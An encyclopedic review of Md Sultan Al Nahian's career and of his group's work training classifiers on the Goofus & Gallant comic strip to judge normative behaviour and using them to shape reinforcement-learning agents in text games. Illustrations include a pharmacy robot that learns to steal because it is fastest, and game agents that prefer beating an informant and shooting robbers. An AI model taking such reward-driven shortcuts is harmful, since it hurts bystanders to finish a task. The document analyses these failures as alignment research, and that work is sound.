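# Md Sultan Al Nahian: career and research on teaching AI systems social norms

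## Education, posts and collaborators

Md Sultan Al Nahian is an assistant professor of computer science at Penn State Harrisburg. Nahian's research covers teaching AI systems social norms and extracting knowledge from medical text. Both lines of work began at the University of Kentucky. The research on norms used a children's comic strip as teaching material, and Nahian did most of it with a small group of co-authors at Kentucky and Georgia Tech.

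### Career

Nahian's website lists a PhD in computer science from the University of Kentucky, then a postdoctoral post at the university's Institute for Biomedical Informatics, and then the current tenure-track post, which leads to a decision on permanent employment. Penn State Harrisburg's *Program Contacts and Faculty* lists Nahian in the School of Science, Engineering, and Technology and among the faculty of its doctoral programme in Engineering and Computing Systems. Nahian has also advertised fully funded places for master's and doctoral students starting in fall 2026, so the Harrisburg research group is probably new.

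Neither page gives a start date for the Harrisburg post. The website also omits the years of the doctorate and the postdoctoral post, and lists no degree before the PhD. The best evidence on the doctorate is the curriculum vitae of Stephen Ware, an associate professor who directs Kentucky's Narrative Intelligence Lab and sat on Nahian's doctoral committee. Ware (2026) gives the dissertation title as "Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories" and lists his committee service as fall 2019 to fall 2023. Nahian probably finished the degree in fall 2023, since Ware's entries for students who have not finished run to "Present". The 2019 date does not show when Nahian enrolled, because Ware joined the Kentucky faculty that same fall. Ware does not name the adviser or the other committee members.

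### Value alignment, norms and reinforcement learning

Nahian's papers define value alignment, the phrase in his dissertation's title, strictly. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) treat it as a property of an intelligent agent, which can only pursue goals and activities that benefit humans. Other computer scientists use the phrase more loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and report that it often means the process of bringing a system's behaviour into line with what people desire, and that authors often use it imprecisely. Nahian's definition is much harder to meet, because people desire things that harm them, so an agent that mostly does as they wish may still pursue something harmful.

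Nahian and co-authors train systems to recognise normative behaviour, which they define as behaviour that conforms to the norms and contracts a society expects. Behaviour that departs from these is non-normative. They add that non-normative behaviour can still have value, which seems right: someone who jumps a queue to fetch an inhaler for a person having an asthma attack breaks a norm but does good. They set morals aside because they consider them harder to define than values or norms, and they leave the philosophical debate over values to others.

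Why train a system to recognise norms, instead of writing them down as rules? Here Al Nahian and colleagues take over an argument from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, so an agent can obey every rule on a list and still defeat the purpose of the list. The usual alternative is to let the agent infer values by watching people, either by imitating them or by learning which outcomes they prefer. They see three difficulties with imitation:

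- Lessons from a demonstration often fail to carry over to other settings.
- Demonstrations take time to collect, and an agent that learns on the job may do harm before it has learned enough.
- Some values are hard to demonstrate, especially those that consist in not doing something. (It is not obvious how one would film a person refraining from theft.)

Many of the agents in question learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole run. In symbols, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

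r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing outside the rewards enters that sum. If the designer rewards only progress on the task (the environmental reward), a rude or criminal action costs the agent nothing unless it slows the task down.

### Quixote

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who were both at Georgia Tech in 2016, developed Quixote, the system that Nahian's research grew out of. Quixote trains an agent to read stories and learn acceptable sequences of events from them. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), notes that there is no user manual for being human and proposes stories as a substitute.

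The US Office of Naval Research illustrated the idea with a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacist, or take the medicine and leave. Without value alignment, it might well select robbery as the fastest and cheapest option.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for bringing the medicine home and loses 1 point per minute. Grabbing the box takes 2 minutes and scores 8, while queueing and paying takes 6 minutes and scores 4, so the robot will learn to steal by trial and error. Quixote adds rewards derived from crowdsourced stories, which many people write on request. If the stories show customers joining the line, speaking to the pharmacist and paying, and each step earns 2 points, the honest visit scores 10, which is more than stealing scores.

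In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Riedl and Harrison argue, much as Soares does, that programmers cannot list everything an aligned agent would need to know, so the agent should learn its values. The approach had some success. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, agents could learn from stories to avoid non-normative behaviour whenever possible.

Nahian's group, however, wanted to replace expensive crowdsourced stories with published ones that already existed. They also wanted to learn a prior, whereas the earlier method learned a policy, or way of acting. Their prior would be a model trained in advance to judge whether described behaviour is normative, which could then bias another system towards certain actions. A story about a pharmacy is not much use to a robot at a bus stop, but a general model for judging behaviour might be, if what it has learned carries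 over.

### Co-authors and grants

By 2020 Harrison had moved to Kentucky, while Riedl remained at Georgia Tech. Riedl is now the Gitesh Ramamurthy Endowed Professor of AI there and directs the Machine Learning Center, with research interests that include story generation and teaching virtual agents to behave safely. The project's doctoral students were Nahian at Kentucky and Spencer Frazier, whom Riedl advised, at Georgia Tech. The 2020 paper credits them with equal contributions.

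Their doctoral work overlaps. Frazier's thesis proposal, *Learning Social Norms from Stories* (2022), has almost the same title as the joint paper, and Harrison was on the committee. Like Nahian's publications, it covers the story-trained classifier, its use in guiding agents and the move to named principles. It also covers topics further from those publications, such as making text generators produce less toxic output and judging behaviour over a sequence of events. The joint papers therefore reflect more than one person's ideas.

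Nahian's other recurring collaborator is Tasmia Tasrin, a doctoral student at Kentucky. Ware, who is also on Tasrin's committee, gives the thesis title as "Augmenting Machine Learning Technique Through Natural Language". Tasrin led a 2021 paper with Nahian, Harrison and others on using guidance in ordinary language to influence reinforcement learning. Tasrin also worked on Nahian's image papers and the 2024 paper about the comic-strip corpus.

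The National Science Foundation, a US government funder of basic research, funded the first joint paper, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020). The paper acknowledges grant 1849231. The foundation's public repository has two records of the paper, one listing that grant and the other listing grant 1849262. The foundation often gives each university in a joint project its own award, which would explain the two numbers, but neither record includes an award's title, holder or amount.

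### Research on images and medical text

An online author index lists ten papers from 2019 to 2025 under the name Md Sultan Al Nahian, though it omits some workshop papers. Five are about norms and value alignment, or more generally about guiding learning agents. The other five are about images or medicine.

The earliest paper, from 2019, uses written descriptions of images to help with visual storytelling, the task of writing a story to fit a series of pictures. A 2021 paper with Tasrin and Harrison similarly uses the meaning of image descriptions to help with visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture.

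Ramakanth Kavuluru co-authored all the medical papers. According to the University of Kentucky's *Ramakanth (Rama) Kavuluru, PhD*, Kavuluru is a professor in the Division of Biomedical Informatics and the computer science department. Al Nahian's work with Kavuluru applies language models to clinical text, health records and social media. One 2025 study used social media to look for barriers to recovery from opioid addiction.

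RadQA-DPO, which Nahian and Kavuluru presented at a biomedical language workshop in 2025, is a system for answering questions about radiology reports. A 2024 preprint with a nearly identical subtitle appears to be an earlier version. The underlying model is an encoder-decoder, a network with one part that reads the input and another that writes the answer. The "DPO" in the name is direct preference optimization, a way of training a model on comparisons between answers. An older recipe trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the first model score well with it. DPO does without the second model. It takes two answers to the same question, a better one (w) and a worse one (l), and minimises

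−log σ(β(Δw − Δl))

Here Δ measures how much more probable an answer has become since this stage of training began. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the better answer's probability rises relative to the worse one's.

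In their 2020 alignment work, Al Nahian and colleagues identified the fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2 on human preferences as the research most similar to their own. The radiology system uses the same family of methods for a more modest purpose, mainly to make answers about scan reports more accurate.

The second medical study, an April 2025 preprint, uses large language models to predict drug overdoses from longitudinal medical records, which follow one patient over time. Nahian wrote it with Kavuluru, Chris Delcher, Daniel Harris and Peter Akpunonu. The models have to forecast an overdose from the patient's history, whereas the answer to a question about a radiology report is usually in the text.

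Nahian worked with the Kentucky doctoral student Motasem Obeidat on another 2025 paper, which compares how well large language models and encoders, which are built to read text rather than write it, identify biomedical terms. He also contributed to LitTx, a 2026 dataset for training systems to extract information about treatments from text.

### The aim of the alignment work

Nahian describes his alignment research as combining language processing and multi-modal machine learning (learning from images as well as words) with reinforcement learning to develop AI systems that align with human values and preferences. AI systems may violate human interests unintentionally in ordinary use, like the robot in the pharmacy, and the research aims to build agents that can make decisions without doing so.

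Harrison has introduced the same line of research more dramatically. The slides for a September 2024 talk at an ethics workshop, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, begin with Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The next slide shows a robot told to fetch groceries. Harrison then covers about four thousand years of storytelling before presenting a "robotic conscience" that learns from comics.

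The 2020 paper described a classifier trained to tell normative from non-normative behaviour in sentences from the comic strip. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, a 2021 preprint, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues applied such a classifier to learning agents. The paper appeared in a journal issue in July 2024. A 2022 preprint used named principles of conduct instead of the two labels, and a 2024 conference paper presented the comic-strip corpus as a resource for practical value alignment.

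## A classifier that learns acceptable behaviour from a comic strip

*Learning Norms from Stories* appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York in February 2020. Al Nahian and colleagues trained a text classifier on a children's comic strip, then tested whether it could recognise acceptable behaviour in quite different stories. Later papers cite the work under either Frazier's or Al Nahian's name, because Frazier is listed first on the December 2019 preprint and Al Nahian on the conference version.

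### The case for a normative prior

The argument for learning a normative prior from stories runs roughly as follows:

1. Demonstrations alone are a poor way to teach values, especially values about what not to do.
2. An agent that starts with strong beliefs about which actions are acceptable needs fewer demonstrations, or perhaps none.
3. Stories contain both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Protagonists often have the virtues a society admires, and antagonists often break its norms.
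4. Most authors leave the norms unstated because they expect readers to know them, but some children's stories make it obvious which behaviour is which.
5. A model that learns to tell the two apart in such stories can also do so elsewhere.

On the second premise, the group thinks only that a prior is more likely to make imitation easier than to replace it. The third premise is true only as a tendency. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, point out that many plots require the hero to do something non-normative, such as violence, for a good end. Labelling every action by whether the hero or the villain performs it would therefore produce wrong labels in most fiction, so the method needs a story whose hero never misbehaves.

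The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. If that premise is false, what the classifier learned from the comic strip is no use as a prior for anything else.

### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus & Gallant* (G&G) is a monthly strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Two panels side by side show two boys in the same situation, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus never does. When guests arrive, for example, Gallant turns the television off and Goofus turns it on. Each panel is therefore already labelled by the name of the boy in it, and the Goofus panels provide examples of what not to do, which demonstrations lack.

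Al Nahian and colleagues took the panel text from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They left out older strips because social conventions have changed since the 1940s. They also replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a classifier could otherwise get a perfect score by looking for the word "Gallant". The resulting dataset had 1,387 sentences. They labelled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative, trained the classifier on half the sentences and kept the other half for testing.

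Each label records only which boy acted, because nobody judged the sentences individually. This is usually harmless, but some panels mix good and bad behaviour. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, a later account of the dataset, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a boy who apologises to his father and says he thinks he broke the camera. Breaking the camera is bad but owning up is good, and their model struggles with such cases.

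They also concede that the corpus is small. Social Chemistry 101, a rival collection, has 292,000 annotated situations. They argue that their sentences are less noisy because each strip exists to teach a particular lesson, whereas material from online forums such as Reddit carries those forums' biases. This is plausible, though their experiments do not compare the strip with a forum-based corpus.

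### Results on the strip itself

The 2020 paper compares four kinds of model, each of which takes one sentence and outputs one of the two labels:

- A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions, reached 68.7% accuracy on the test half.
- A deep pyramid convolutional network, which other researchers had designed to detect positive and negative sentiment, reached 75.4%.
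- XLNet, a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text, reached 84.6% after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, specific dataset.
- BERT, another pretrained language model, reached 90.8% after fine-tuning.

Without any training on the strip, BERT and XLNet scored only 61.4% and 60.6%, so most of their success came from the roughly 700 training sentences. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the advantage of BERT and XLNet to the way they adjust a word's representation to the rest of the sentence, whereas the LSTM represents a word the same way wherever it occurs. Adjusting for context should help when the same verb can describe a kind act or a theft.

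Twenty human participants scored 81.8%. BERT had been trained on hundreds of labelled examples from the same strip, and the participants were answering a slightly different question, so the scores don't show that BERT understands manners better than people do.

The classifier appears to detect more than an unpleasant tone. In the 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf sentiment model on the strip's text, and it scored 62.5%, compared with 94.1% for a newly trained BERT. Peng and colleagues compared sentiment labels with the classifier's labels on 600 science-fiction sentences, half of them machine-written, and the two sets of labels matched only 53% of the time.

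The 94.1% accuracy comes from a BERT trained on 832 of the 1,387 sentences. When Al Nahian and colleagues used only the 819 panels for which they also had good images, with 655 for training, BERT's accuracy on the text alone fell to 72.9%. Adding the images raised it to 76.8%. The researchers do not explain the 21-point drop, which is very large for a loss of 177 training sentences. The high scores may depend a good deal on which sentences are in the corpus.

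### Transfer to other stories

To test the fifth premise, Nahian's group took stories from two other sources. The first was *Plotto*, a 1928 book that lists thousands of plot points to give writers ideas. The second was plot summaries from fan sites for science-fiction series and films, including *Babylon 5* and *Star Wars*. Five crowd workers labelled each item. The group kept a *Plotto* item if at least four workers agreed on its label, and a science-fiction sentence only if all five did.

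This left 555 of 900 phrases from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 sentences from science fiction. The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the items people disagree on, which are presumably the hard ones. All the transfer scores therefore come from fairly clear cases.

The classifier trained on the strip was tested on the new stories in two ways. In zero-shot transfer, it received no further training. In fine-tuned transfer, it was first trained on some labelled examples of the new stories. The table gives accuracy, with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, explained below) in brackets.

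| Model and training | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, zero-shot | 74.1% (0.338) | 65.0% (0.381) |
| XLNet, zero-shot | 54.3% (0.307) | 73.1% (0.427) |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 83.8% (0.544) | 87.4% (0.747) |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 83.8% (0.552) | 83.9% (0.658) |

Al Nahian and colleagues take the zero-shot results as evidence of a strong prior. Whether 74.1% is impressive depends on how many of the test items are normative. They do not state this number, but it can be inferred from their other figures. The calculation that follows is not theirs.

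Precision is the share of the classifier's "normative" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of normative items it identifies. Zero-shot BERT has a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 0.535 on *Plotto*. Let p be the share of test items that are normative.

- BERT finds 0.535p of the items and misses 0.465p.
- For every 0.494 correct "normative" verdicts there are 0.506 wrong ones, so the wrong ones come to 0.535p × 0.506/0.494, or about 0.548p.
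- All the errors together come to 1.013p. Accuracy is 0.741, so they must equal 0.259.

Hence p is about 0.256, and only about 26% of the items are normative. (*Plotto* is built on conflict, so this is not surprising.) Half of 555 is about 278, and these whole numbers reproduce every published figure for BERT:

| | BERT's verdict: normative | BERT's verdict: non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled normative (71) | 38 | 33 |
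| Labelled non-normative (207) | 39 | 168 |

BERT gets 206 items right, one fewer than a program that always answers "non-normative". Its 74.1% accuracy is therefore no evidence of transfer.

The MCC is a better guide, because a program cannot raise it by favouring the commoner label. With TP and TN for the correct "normative" and "non-normative" verdicts, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is

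MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the correct ones scores about 0. If a classifier always gives the same answer, the formula's denominator is zero, so the score is set to 0 by convention. For BERT, the numerator is 38 × 168 − 39 × 33 = 5,097 and the denominator is about 15,080, which gives 0.338.

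BERT therefore did transfer something it learned from the strip. Of the items it labels "normative", 49% are normative, compared with 26% of all items. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the chi-squared statistic for the 278 items is 278 × 0.338², or about 32, and a value above 4 would already be unusual by chance. The signal is still weak for a system meant to restrain an agent, since about half of the behaviour it labels normative is non-normative.

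XLNet has the opposite problem. Its accuracy on *Plotto* is only 54.3%, yet its MCC is close to BERT's. It correctly labelled 65 of the 71 normative items, but it also labelled 121 of the 207 non-normative ones as normative, compared with 39 for BERT. BERT is clearly the better choice here for keeping an agent from violating norms.

The same method puts the normative share of the science-fiction test set at about 63%, or 140 of 223 items, so always answering "normative" would score about the same. Zero-shot BERT scores only slightly above that baseline, at 65.0%, while XLNet scores ten points above it. Al Nahian and colleagues write that zero-shot transfer went worse on science fiction than on *Plotto*. By MCC, however, it went better for both models, and the apparent decline mostly reflects the different mix of labels.

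BERT has the higher zero-shot MCC on *Plotto*, but XLNet has the higher score on science fiction, so someone with no labels for a new kind of story could not tell in advance which model to use.

Fine-tuning helps a lot, but on *Plotto* it mainly reduces false positives. The number of items BERT wrongly labels normative falls from 39 to 13, while the number it correctly labels normative rises only from 38 to 39. The tables include no BERT model trained only on *Plotto* or only on science fiction, so it is unclear how much training on the strip first contributed to these scores, if it helped at all.

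In their 2021 follow-up, Al Nahian and colleagues give the earlier zero-shot transfer results as 83% and 85%, which appears to be an error. The earlier paper's preprint and conference version have the same tables, in which 83.8% is the fine-tuned accuracy on *Plotto* and the best zero-shot accuracies are 74.1% and 73.1%. Neither version has a transfer accuracy of 85%, although fine-tuned BERT's recall on science fiction is 0.85.

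### Surprising or wrong?

The group defines normative behaviour by what a society expects, but "expects" can mean "predicts" or "demands". The survey used to collect the labels leaned towards "predicts", because it prompted the crowd workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context.

Surprising behaviour and wrong behaviour often coincide, but not always. Giving a kidney to a stranger is surprising and admirable, while driving slightly over the speed limit breaks a rule without surprising anyone. The difference is greater in fiction, because readers of a murder mystery expect a murder. For science fiction, the workers also had to judge each event by the standards of its fictional universe.

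The human participants who labelled the comic strip followed the same procedure. When they called an action normative, they were right 92.5% of the time, but they called nearly a quarter of Gallant's actions non-normative. They may have been careless, or the procedure may explain the result. Gallant's switching off the television the moment guests arrive is surprising, for example, and participants who followed the prompt might well have labelled it non-normative.

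The classifier learned what a children's magazine's writers think boys ought to do, but the transfer tests scored it on what American adults find unsurprising in a plot. Some of its errors may come from the difference between these two ideas of a norm rather than from a failure to learn.

### Objections to the approach

Al Nahian and colleagues say that the strip teaches Western, specifically American, values, and that anyone with a labelled dataset from another society could retrain the models on it. The method allows this, but such datasets are scarce. Peng and colleagues found that general sources of normative behaviour are hard to find, and they add that even the United States has no single culture. Someone must also choose the source. In their review of value alignment research, McKinlay and colleagues note that technical work often ignores this step, although choosing a system's values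 is itself a value-laden decision.

The strip's norms have also changed over time. The journalist Julie Beck read decades of strips at the Library of Congress for a 2023 article, excerpted on the history site Bunk, and found that they reflect changes in what adults expect of children. In the 1950s, Gallant held back his tears when he was hurt, while Goofus cried. Since 2000, Gallant has been the more open of the two about his feelings. A classifier trained on the earlier strips would have learned nearly the opposite lesson about crying. Starting the corpus in 1995 avoids the worst of this, but the classifier's norms stay fixed after training even as society's change. Hadfield (2025) argues more generally in *Alignment is social* that static documents are not enough and that AI systems need to adapt as a society's norms change.

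A more immediate problem is that the classifier sees one sentence at a time, but whether an action is acceptable often depends on what came before. For example, "He took the medicine and left" describes a theft only if he hasn't paid. The group acknowledges this limitation and adds that it matters most for agents that learn tasks with many steps, but the 2020 paper offers no remedy.

They also warn that anyone who swaps the two labels gets a classifier that prefers bad behaviour, and could use it to make a language model produce abuse or push a robot towards harm. They reply that the prior is mainly meant to supplement demonstrations, so further demonstrations of good behaviour might correct the agent before its training ends. That would help if the prior were faulty by accident, but a malicious developer would be unlikely to supply those demonstrations.

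### Later use and criticism

In June 2026, the University of Kentucky's record of the paper by Al Nahian and colleagues listed 23 citations in Scopus, an index of academic literature. Much of the follow-up work comes from the original authors and their students.

The first substantial use was by Peng and colleagues, including Frazier and Riedl, who trained the language model GPT-2 with normative classifiers to describe less bad behaviour. GPT-2 continued a story by one sentence, the classifier labelled the sentence, and a "non-normative" label added a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Human judges compared the output before and after this training and found that the share of non-normative sentences fell from 73% to 53% for a GPT-2 model adapted to *Plotto*, and from 27% to 18% for one adapted to science fiction.

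Their largest reduction, from 58% to 23%, was on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The classifier trained on the comic strip "did not transfer well to ROCstories", so they collected new labels and trained another from scratch. Most events in ROCStories, such as going for a jog, are neither good nor bad, and the strip has no neutral character. Peng and colleagues suggest adding a third label for neutral sentences when a user wants only normative ones.

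In the 2024 slides *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, Harrison calls the limitation of the strip's two labels "Black and White Morality". The group had already added named principles to those labels in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022).

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis from outside the group, credits the 2020 paper with showing that a system can learn norms from stories. Alcaraz criticises this family of methods on two grounds. Some depend on text, which cannot fully capture many of the situations in which norms apply. All need something to judge the agent's behaviour, so they can only be as good as those judgements. The *Plotto* figures give some support to the second criticism.

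The problem the group set out to solve is still unsolved for much stronger systems. *NormGym* (2026), a test published in November, places agents built on current language models in communities with unfamiliar norms. The agents learn only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break the norms. They therefore have to misbehave before they can improve, which is one of the harms a normative prior is supposed to prevent.

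## Using the classifier to guide a learning agent

In their 2020 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues only speculated that a classifier trained on a comic strip could restrain an agent. In a 2021 preprint, they tested this by attaching the classifier to reinforcement learning agents in three small text games. Some of the agents behaved better, but the formulas in the preprint can reward the wrong thing, and the classifier misjudged many of the actions.

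### Two sources of reward

A post office robot rewarded only for stamping forms would learn to ignore customers who need help, because helping them earns nothing. The stamping reward is the environmental reward. Al Nahian and colleagues add a normative reward, based on the classifier's judgement of each action, so that the task's designer can concentrate on the task itself.

The group tried multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. They argue that a sum is hard to tune because the rewards may be on different scales. With a sum, the agent may pursue one reward and ignore the other, or settle on a compromise that is neither polite nor useful for the task. They also tried policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions.

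### Three worlds

Each game puts the task and the norms in a different relation:

- **Playground World** has no real conflict. A child must collect sports gear, put it on, join a team meeting and go out to play. The child can also help teammates or interrupt them, but neither is necessary.
- **Superhero World** makes bad behaviour efficient. The hero has to get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. Beating the informant and shooting the robber is a shorter route than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.
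- **Clerk World** makes kindness expensive. The clerk looks for forms and stamps them, and each time the clerk helps or talks to someone, one randomly chosen form stops being worth anything. Nothing the clerk can do is obviously wrong.

At every step the game lists the available commands and the agent picks one. But the classifier works on sentences, and whoever writes a sentence can make almost any action sound good or bad, so the researchers recruited 50 crowd workers to describe the actions. For the command "eat carrot" in a grocery aisle with a mouse on the floor, one worker wrote that he ate the carrot but it was gross. Each action got three descriptions, and the game chose one at random each time the action came up.

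### Three ways to use the classifier

All the agents use an actor-critic design, which has two neural networks. The actor gives each available action a score, called a logit, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely.

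For each description, the classifier outputs a score N for "normative" and a score U for "non-normative". Either can be negative. With E for the environmental reward and R for the reward the agent learns from, the three designs are:

- GG-pos: R = E × N
- GG-mix: R = E × (N − U)
- GG-shaped: new logit = old logit × (N − U), with R = E

As an invented example, suppose stamping a form earns a reward of 5 and the description makes the clerk sound gruff, so N = 1 and U = 2. GG-pos gives 5 × 1 = 5, the full reward, because it ignores U. GG-mix gives 5 × (1 − 2) = −5. If a politer description has N = 2 and U = −1, GG-pos gives 10 and GG-mix gives 15.

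For GG-shaped, suppose the actor's logits are 2 for stamping and 1 for helping a customer, giving probabilities of 73% and 27%. If N − U is 0.5 for stamping and 3 for helping, multiplying each logit by its N − U gives new logits of 1 and 3, and the probability of helping rises to 88%.

Other researchers invented policy shaping to let people advise a learning agent, and Harrison and Riedl had worked on a version for deep networks by 2017. Here a classifier gives the advice, which is new. In another 2021 paper, Tasrin, Nahian and Harrison used policy shaping with generated advice in ordinary language, but that advice was meant to help the agent succeed at its task.

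Al Nahian and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the training loss, as Peng and colleagues had done to make GPT-2 describe less bad behaviour. Agents trained this way generally struggled to converge on a stable policy.

### Problems with the formulas

Because GG-pos and GG-mix multiply by the environmental reward, a step that earns no environmental reward earns no normative reward either. In Clerk World, helping a customer earns nothing from the environment, so E = 0 and R = 0 however kind the action is, and an agent that learns from R has no incentive to help.

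Multiplying by N − U also causes problems when the number being multiplied is negative. If an action carries a penalty of −5 and N − U is −1, GG-mix turns the penalty into a reward of 5. This may never have happened in the experiments, since the task rewards that the preprint describes are all positive. The problem is more serious for GG-shaped, because an actor's logits can easily be negative. Suppose the logits are −2 for insulting a customer and 1 for helping, so the agent insults the customer only 5% of the time. The classifier also rates the insult as worse, with N − U at −3 for the insult and 3 for helping. The new logits are 6 and 3, which raises the probability of an insult to 95%.

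GG-shaped can even make an action less likely when the classifier favours it. Adding the same arbitrary constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can reverse the effect of the classifier's advice. Subtracting 3 from each logit in the earlier example gives −1 for stamping and −2 for helping, which describe the same policy as 2 and 1. Multiplying these new logits by the same 0.5 and 3 gives −0.5 and −6, so the probability of helping falls from 27% to 0.4% instead of rising to 88%.

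Training might push the actor's logits into a range where this rarely happens, but the formula doesn't require it. The group may also have implemented something different from what they printed. The group promises in the preprint to release the experiment code on full publication, which would settle the question.

### What the agents did

The researchers trained each agent five times in each world, for 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World, and compared it with a baseline that learned from environmental reward alone. To measure behaviour, they labelled some actions as task-oriented and others as normative, and calculated

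normative actions / (normative actions + task-oriented actions)

In Superhero World they compared normative with non-normative actions instead. The agents never saw these labels.

| World | Task score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | All agents reach the maximum | GG-pos and GG-shaped choose normative actions about 40% of the time; the baseline learns they are unnecessary |
| Superhero | All agents reach the maximum | GG-pos and GG-mix almost always take the normative route; GG-shaped does so more often than not; the baseline prefers the violent route |
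| Clerk | The baseline scores highest; GG-shaped gets about 40% of the best score | GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever help; GG-shaped is 2 to 6 times more normative |

The Superhero result is the most encouraging because the agents gave up a shortcut and still stopped the robbery. The robot in the pharmacy should likewise give up the shortcut and still complete its task. Superhero is also the world where multiplying the rewards has the best chance of working, because both routes lead to rewarded steps and the classifier can make one route's rewards larger.

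Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone in Clerk World because the normative reward did not make up for the lost task reward. If the agents used the printed formulas, there was no normative reward for helping. GG-shaped avoids this problem because it changes the choice of action directly. They conclude that it handles complicated trade-offs better. However, it loses 60% of the achievable score, which a post office might reasonably find unacceptable.

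The Playground result is harder to explain. Helping a teammate earns no environmental reward there either, so the agent has no reason to do it under the GG-pos formula, yet about 40% of the actions that counted were normative. The definition of "normative" may partly explain this. The preprint defines normative actions as everything outside the minimum needed for the task, except actions that make the agent fail. Read literally, that could include annoying a teammate or just looking around the room.

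The labels also came from the researchers; the crowd workers only wrote descriptions of actions. None of the three experiments had people watch the trained agents and judge their conduct. The preprint's abstract describes the resulting policies as "perceived as being more normative", but the experiments do not test how people perceive them.

### How the classifier scored the actions

The preprint includes average classifier scores for 36 actions, rescaled from the raw output. A selection shows the trouble:

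| Action | Normative score | Non-normative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 |
| Persuade robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

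For 31 of the 36 actions, the normative score is the higher of the two. The exceptions are beating the informant and walking north, south, east or west. Judged by the gap between the scores, walking south is the worst thing anyone can do in these worlds, and shooting the robbers is slightly better than talking them into surrender. (The two scores for an action do not add up to 1, and the preprint does not explain the rescaling, so the raw scores may not always fall in the same order.)

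The classifier barely separates helping teammates from annoying them in Playground World, which was supposed to be the easy case because it most resembles the comic strip. The low scores for walking may also have affected Clerk World, where the clerk has to walk around to find forms. GG-shaped may have lost part of its task score because the classifier steered it away from walking, and not only because it stopped to help people. According to the preprint, the fall in task reward late in training did not come from an increase in normative actions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

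The wording of the descriptions also affected the agent's behaviour. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix with each of the three sets of descriptions, keeping everything else the same. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred normative actions. With the third, the classifier misclassified some actions and the agent mixed good behaviour with bad.

This probably explains why GG-shaped was less consistent than the other two in Superhero World. GG-pos and GG-mix learn from rewards over thousands of episodes, so the effect of a bad description can average out. GG-shaped uses the classifier at every choice, so a bad description immediately changes how it ranks the actions. It also needs the classifier and a description of every available action for as long as it runs, while the other two could in principle run without them after training.

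### Later methods

Some later methods avoid the sign problem. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, also use policy shaping with text classifiers in text games, but they combine probabilities instead of multiplying logits:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. A weighted average lies between the two numbers being averaged, so an action that is unlikely under both the agent and the classifier stays unlikely.

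They tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing and other violations. They compared it with an older method that uses a classifier during training to subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value when the action looks harmful. The table shows violations relative to a random agent, which scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | All violations |
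|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |

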